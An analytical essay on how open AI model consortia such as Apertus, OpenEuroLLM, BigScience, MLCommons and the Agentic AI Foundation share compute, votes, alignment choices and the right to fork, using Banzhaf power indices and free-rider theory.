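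Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, CSCS. Swisscom (2025) reports that CSCS contributed more than 10 million GPU hours. Money came from the universities' supervisory board and partners, mainly Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecoms company. The first models appeared in September 2025, and CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 in July.

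The other two consortia have no shared model. MLCommons builds benchmarks, standard tests of AI systems' speed and safety. The Agentic AI Foundation, launched in December 2025, looks after shared software for AI agents, such as MCP, a protocol that connects models to outside tools.

| Consortium | Compute | Data and staff | Who decides | Who controls post-training | Can members leave with the result? |
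|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience | French public grant | Volunteers and Hugging Face staff | Consensus, with a final say for Hugging Face's chief scientist | Not the project's main aim | Yes, under a licence that covers how people use the model |
| OpenEuroLLM | Mainly EU supercomputers | 20 partners | Coordinator and partners, probably under a partnership agreement | No aligned version yet | Yes |
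| Apertus | Swiss national supercomputer | Mostly the two universities | Three research leads | The project team | Yes |
| MLCommons | No shared model | Members | Member companies and academics vote | None | No model to take |
| Agentic AI Foundation | No shared model | Members | Board with eight guaranteed seats and some shared ones | None | Only open software |

Post-training is everything done to a model after pretraining, including alignment, and it is the stage where people's preferences matter most. Linåker and colleagues found little open collaboration on it. The methods are complex and expensive, teams revise them quickly, and developers regard them as commercially sensitive. Open projects therefore share less at this stage than at any other.

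### How the Apertus team chose its judges

Apertus is the only one of the five whose members have jointly trained a model towards stated preferences, and a single team made the choices. In *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), an AI classifier labelled 380,537 prompts uncontroversial, such as technical or factual questions, and 72,698 controversial. An existing reward model called Skywork scored responses to the uncontroversial prompts. For the controversial ones, Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rated responses from 1 to 9 by how well they followed the Swiss AI Charter. The team wrote the charter's 11 articles, drawing on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus.

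How a prompt was classified determined which judge applied. The classifier matched human labels 73% of the time. The human volunteers, all from the two universities, agreed with one another in only 66% of pairings, so reasonable people would have classified some prompts differently.

The team then surveyed 163 Swiss residents. On average, 97.3% of those who took a side agreed that chatbots should follow a given article. This is weak evidence of public control, because few people would oppose an article called "Preventing Harm", and the main survey question asked only for reactions to finished articles. Respondents also ranked the articles, which was more informative. They put verified facts and sound reasoning first and collective decision-making much lower. But the published instruction to the AI judge contains the whole charter and doesn't weight the articles.

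Schlag (2026), one of the three leads, confirms in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* that the team trained Apertus's behaviour without direct human feedback and that the charter reflects "our current view". The team has said it plans to open the charter to wider participation.

Schlag also argues that whoever trains a model decides its values, so relying on foreign models leaves those decisions to foreign developers. Yet the Skywork reward model, built on Meta's Llama, scored the responses to 84% of Apertus's alignment prompts. Reward models can keep leanings from the language models they are built on, so companies with no role in Apertus may have influenced it more than some of its partners did. However, the Apertus team chose the models that did the scoring and published its data and code, so others can repeat the scoring with a model they prefer.

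### Votes and voting power

The company, the university and the community organisation could vote on such choices instead of leaving them to one team. They would need to choose the voting rule carefully, because a member's share of the votes can be a very poor measure of its influence on the result.

Suppose votes follow annotation volume, so the three members have 80, 15 and 5% of the votes, and a proposal needs more than half. The company decides every proposal, however the other two vote. If the shares are instead 45, 45 and 10%, any two members can outvote the third, so the community organisation has as much power as the company.

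The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, makes this precise. To calculate it for member $i$, list every way the other members could vote and count the cases, $s_i$, in which $i$'s own vote would change the result. The index is $i$'s share of all such cases:

$$B_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

For each member of a three-member consortium, there are four ways the other two can vote. If the votes are split 45/45/10, the community organisation changes the result in the two cases where the company and the university disagree. The company and the university each also change the result only when the other two members disagree, so every member's index is a third. If the split is 80/15/5, the company alone decides the result in all four cases.

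Changing the threshold can redistribute power without changing anybody's votes. The table keeps the shares at 80/15/5.

| Votes needed | Company's index | University's index | Community organisation's index | Voting patterns that pass a proposal, out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4 |
| More than 80% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 3 |
| At least 90% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2 |
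| All | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1 |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% removes all the community organisation's power, even though it sounds like protection for small members. The company and the university now need each other to reach the threshold, and together they can reach it without the community organisation. The university therefore has as much power as the company, despite having less than a fifth as many votes.

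The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, so it is the same kind of measure as decisiveness in the voting theory described earlier. It therefore ignores alliances. If the university almost always sided with the company, the community organisation would rarely decide the outcome under the 45/45/10 rule.

### What membership fees buy

Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists what each level of membership costs and includes. Eight platinum members pay $350,000 each and have guaranteed seats on the governing board. Gold members pay $200,000 and can stand for election to seats that their tier shares. Silver members pay $5,000 to $75,000, depending on their size, and can nominate people for committees. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can join free, but have no vote and no seat on the board. (These prices are for organisations that already belong to the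 Linux Foundation, the foundation's parent body.)

No one else can buy a guaranteed seat now, because the platinum tier is full. Salivio (2026), in *Agentic AI foundation names David Nalley as Board Chair*, reports that 18 gold members joined in February. At the listed price, they would pay $3.6 million in total, compared with $2.8 million from all eight platinum members. So the platinum members' advantage comes partly from having joined early.

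The gold members' power depends on whether the platinum members vote together. Suppose the gold tier had three seats, making a board of 11, and its three directors voted as a bloc. If the eight platinum directors voted independently, the gold bloc would decide the result in 71% of the possible combinations of platinum votes. If the platinum directors always agreed, the gold bloc would never decide the result. A list of board seats doesn't show which case is closer to how the directors actually vote.

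MLCommons charges larger companies more but gives them the same class of vote as smaller ones. According to MLCommons' *Get Involved*, companies with at least 500 employees paid $90,000 a year plus a joining fee of the same amount, before an increase planned for June 2025. Companies with 10 to 499 employees paid a fifth as much. Both groups could vote, as could academics, who paid nothing. Non-profits and government bodies with at least 10 employees paid the same dues as companies but had no vote. MLCommons' *Join Our Community* adds that representatives of voting members can chair working groups and stand for the board.

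In the running example, the company and a professor from the university could therefore vote at MLCommons. The community organisation could not, even if it paid full dues, because it is a non-profit. Neither the university nor the community organisation would have a vote in the Agentic AI Foundation's free tier.

This exclusion matters less than it would in a group that aligned a model, because members of both bodies still train their own models as they like. But MLCommons produces a safety benchmark called AILuminate, and a developer who trains a model to do well on a safety test adopts some of the testers' ideas about what is safe. MLCommons lets anyone join the working group for that benchmark, including people with no vote, so joining is one of the cheaper ways for a small organisation to have some influence.

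### Who decides what to vote on

Equal voting power doesn't guarantee equal influence if one member chooses the options. Suppose each of the three organisations has one vote on how the model should answer the symptom question. If they rank the three answers as before, the practical answer, which is the second choice of both the company and the university, would beat either alternative by two votes to one.

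If the university drafts the proposals, it can limit the choice to the long answer and the company's cautious one. The community organisation then votes for the long answer as the lesser evil, and the university gets its favourite, even though each member's Banzhaf index is still a third.

The company can't do the same, because its cautious answer loses to both of the other answers. But if it controls the compute, it can train only a cautious model and offer the other two members that model or none. Both might accept, making the vote unanimous.

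In real projects, partners make many decisions before anybody votes. OpenGPT-X, a German project with 10 partners, assigned roles in its grant agreement, and Linåker and colleagues report that one university was responsible for evaluating the model. A partner that joins after the application is submitted may find that others have already divided up the important work.

Deadlines have a similar effect. BigScience had to finish its training data before its allotted time on the supercomputer began. Akiki and colleagues say that work on data governance should have come before the choice of data sources, but there wasn't time, so the groups did as much as they could in parallel. The agency that granted the compute could therefore affect the data through its timetable, without expressing any view about them.

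### Do the largest members steer?

Widder, West and Whittaker (2023) argue in *Open (For Business)* that publishing AI models does little to spread power, because a few large companies still control the compute, data and development tools. If their argument also holds for consortia, the members with the most resources will steer the project whatever the voting rule.

BigScience partly fits this prediction. Its stated rule was to address the concerns of everyone affected by a decision before going ahead. But only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and its chief scientist had final authority. Most discussions took place on the company's messaging system. When consensus took too long and a deadline was close, Hugging Face often assigned its own resources to solve the problem. Akiki and colleagues, several of whom worked at Hugging Face, doubt that the project would have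 succeeded otherwise.

However, Hugging Face was a start-up, and the French state supplied the supercomputer. The company had influence because its staff could work on the project every day and because it linked the volunteers to the machine. It had final authority, but that doesn't mean it overruled anyone. Of the 24 participants who answered a survey at the end, most of those who suggested changes wanted a bit more steering, more funding or the chance to join earlier.

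Staff time is also a problem for much richer participants. EuroHPC JU's *New EuroHPC Project to Strengthen Europe’s Role in AI for Science* (2026) describes an EU-funded office meant to ensure that European views count in the Trillion Parameter Consortium, an international group working on AI for science. If European institutions need a dedicated office to be heard, a community organisation with a few employees will struggle to use a seat it has won.

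The evidence from Apertus is mixed. Swisscom helped to pay, but all three leads come from the universities, and nothing in the technical report suggests that Swisscom chose the charter or the judges. CSCS has no lead either, but ETH Zurich runs it, so this tells us little. But the team's reliance on Alibaba's and Meta's models supports Widder, West and Whittaker's broader point. Large companies influenced the project without joining it, because they had already built tools that would have been expensive for the team to replace.

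The Agentic AI Foundation fits the prediction best on paper, since its most expensive tier has the guaranteed seats. An executive from AWS, Amazon's cloud business and a platinum member, chairs the board. In an account of its first steps, though, the foundation says it wants to keep important technologies from falling under the proprietary control of a few companies. Eight companies sharing control is better than one company having it, but it does little for organisations that can't afford a seat.

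### Or do small members free-ride?

Large members often make the opposite complaint, that they pay for everyone else. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser gave the classic explanation in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), which dealt mainly with NATO. Once one country pays for a defence that protects all its allies, the allies have little reason to add to it.

Suppose a company, a university and a community organisation fund a shared model. Each organisation's benefit from a total investment of $G$ is $v \log G$, where $v$ is 80 for the company, 15 for the university and 5 for the community organisation, and each unit of investment costs 1. An organisation gains from adding another unit only while the total is below its own $v$. The company therefore invests 80, and the other two invest nothing because the total is already higher than either would have paid for. The combined benefit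 to all three, minus the cost, would be highest at a total of 100, so the model is underfunded by 20 even though the company pays for everything.

The records show signs of this. More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience, and Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work from 365 of them, though others may have helped in ways that left no trace. Linåker and colleagues found that organisations want good datasets but are reluctant to share their own. In OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), the coordinator gave special credit to "the core partners". This hints that some of the 20 partners did much more than others, but one polite sentence in a press release is weak evidence.

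The theory does worse at explaining why so many organisations pay to join the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation looks after open software that anyone can use free, yet its membership rose from 146 in February 2026 to 247 in August, according to Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). Some of the new members joined free, but others paid, including the bank Wells Fargo at gold level. The paying members presumably wanted things that non-members can't have and small members can't free-ride on, such as a chance at a board seat, early information or publicity.

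Both accounts predict that large members will pay the most, so knowing who contributed what can't show which account is right. They differ on whether small members get a model they would have chosen. Olson and Zeckhauser assume that everyone values the same thing. That assumption fits shared pretraining fairly well, because a model that is better at language is more useful to almost everyone, but it fits alignment badly, because members may want opposite things.

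Even pretraining involves some conflict. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* describes the consortium's new base model, whose training data are about 80% English. The other 20% covers 35 languages, an average of less than 0.6% each. All the partners share the model, but speakers of the smaller languages probably get less from it. They could reasonably object to being called free riders for contributing less.

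In the three-organisation consortium, the company could easily be right that it pays for nearly everything while the community organisation is also right that the company makes all the decisions.

### Seats and vetoes

One safeguard is to allocate votes by type of member instead of selling them. The consortium could reserve a third of the votes for companies, a third for researchers and a third for community groups, however many members each group had. Any two groups could then pass a proposal, and the company would gain nothing by registering its departments separately. MLCommons takes a small step in this direction by letting academics vote free. Deciding who can speak for each group is harder, because a few well-staffed charities might end up holding the community votes, and their views could differ from those of the people they serve.

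OpenEuroLLM also works with outside experts through what the team behind LUMI, one of the supercomputers involved, calls an Open Strategic Partnership Board. Such boards can provide useful advice, but outsiders need a vote or a veto to be sure of affecting a decision.

A veto gives small members power over any decision it covers, but it also slows decisions down. Because a failed proposal leaves things as they are, a veto also favours whoever chose the starting model and the default settings. A developer from EleutherAI, another open-model group, told Linåker and colleagues that BigScience's committees had taken a great deal of work and time. Where a project has a fixed slot on a supercomputer, a veto may hold only until the training run has to start.

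Vetoes also protect members only on matters that come to a vote. If the company's engineers treat the reward model or the strength of the KL penalty as technical details, the community organisation will never get to object. The three organisations should therefore list the choices that need everyone's approval. Judging by the experiments described earlier, the list should include the written principles, the reward models or AI judges, the rule for combining scores, the assignment of annotators and the decision to release. A simple majority could decide everything else, which would keep the project moving.

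A neutral host could reduce the advantage of whoever runs the training. An employee of the National Library of Norway told Linåker and colleagues that competing organisations had worked together through the library because it couldn't favour any of them. If a library or a public computing centre trained the shared model, the company could no longer present the others with a finished product. The host could do so instead, so it should have no strong views about medical advice.

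OpenEuroLLM could still adopt rules like these. According to KIberblick's German report *Prelude 9B* (2026), Prelude is not yet trained to follow instructions or aligned for safety, and a conversational version should follow within weeks. As the 20 partners work on that version, somebody will have to choose the preference data and the judges.

### Leaving with the model

The last safeguard is the right to fork, which means taking a copy of the model and developing it separately. Apertus and Prelude both use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify the model and use it commercially. A member that loses every vote can leave with the same model as everyone else, and non-members can take a copy too.

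This right is of little use to anyone who wants to redo the pretraining. Training the larger Apertus model took 4,096 GPUs for three months, or about 9 million GPU hours. AI Sweden, an OpenEuroLLM partner, quotes one of its researchers as saying that no single actor can match the resources needed for models of this size.

Changing an existing model's behaviour is much cheaper than pretraining a new one. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how a local company, Artificialy, fine-tuned the smaller Apertus model for a Swiss canton, which uses it to translate government documents. The community organisation could similarly train the shared base model on its own 5,000 comparisons, perhaps with rented hardware. The right to fork is therefore more valuable in disputes about alignment than one would expect from the cost of pretraining.

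It has that value only if the consortium publishes more than the finished model, which the company's preferences would already have shaped. The community organisation would do better starting from the base model from before alignment, with the preference data and the training code. Apertus provides all of these, along with copies of the model saved during training.

A fork also goes out of date. The Apertus team trained version 1.5 on more text and added images and audio. Anyone who had realigned the first version would have to repeat the work or fall behind, and would face the same choice after every later release. A small organisation might have the resources to do this once but not every year.

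The community organisation's own version might also attract few users. Linåker and colleagues cite research showing that 1% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99% of downloads.
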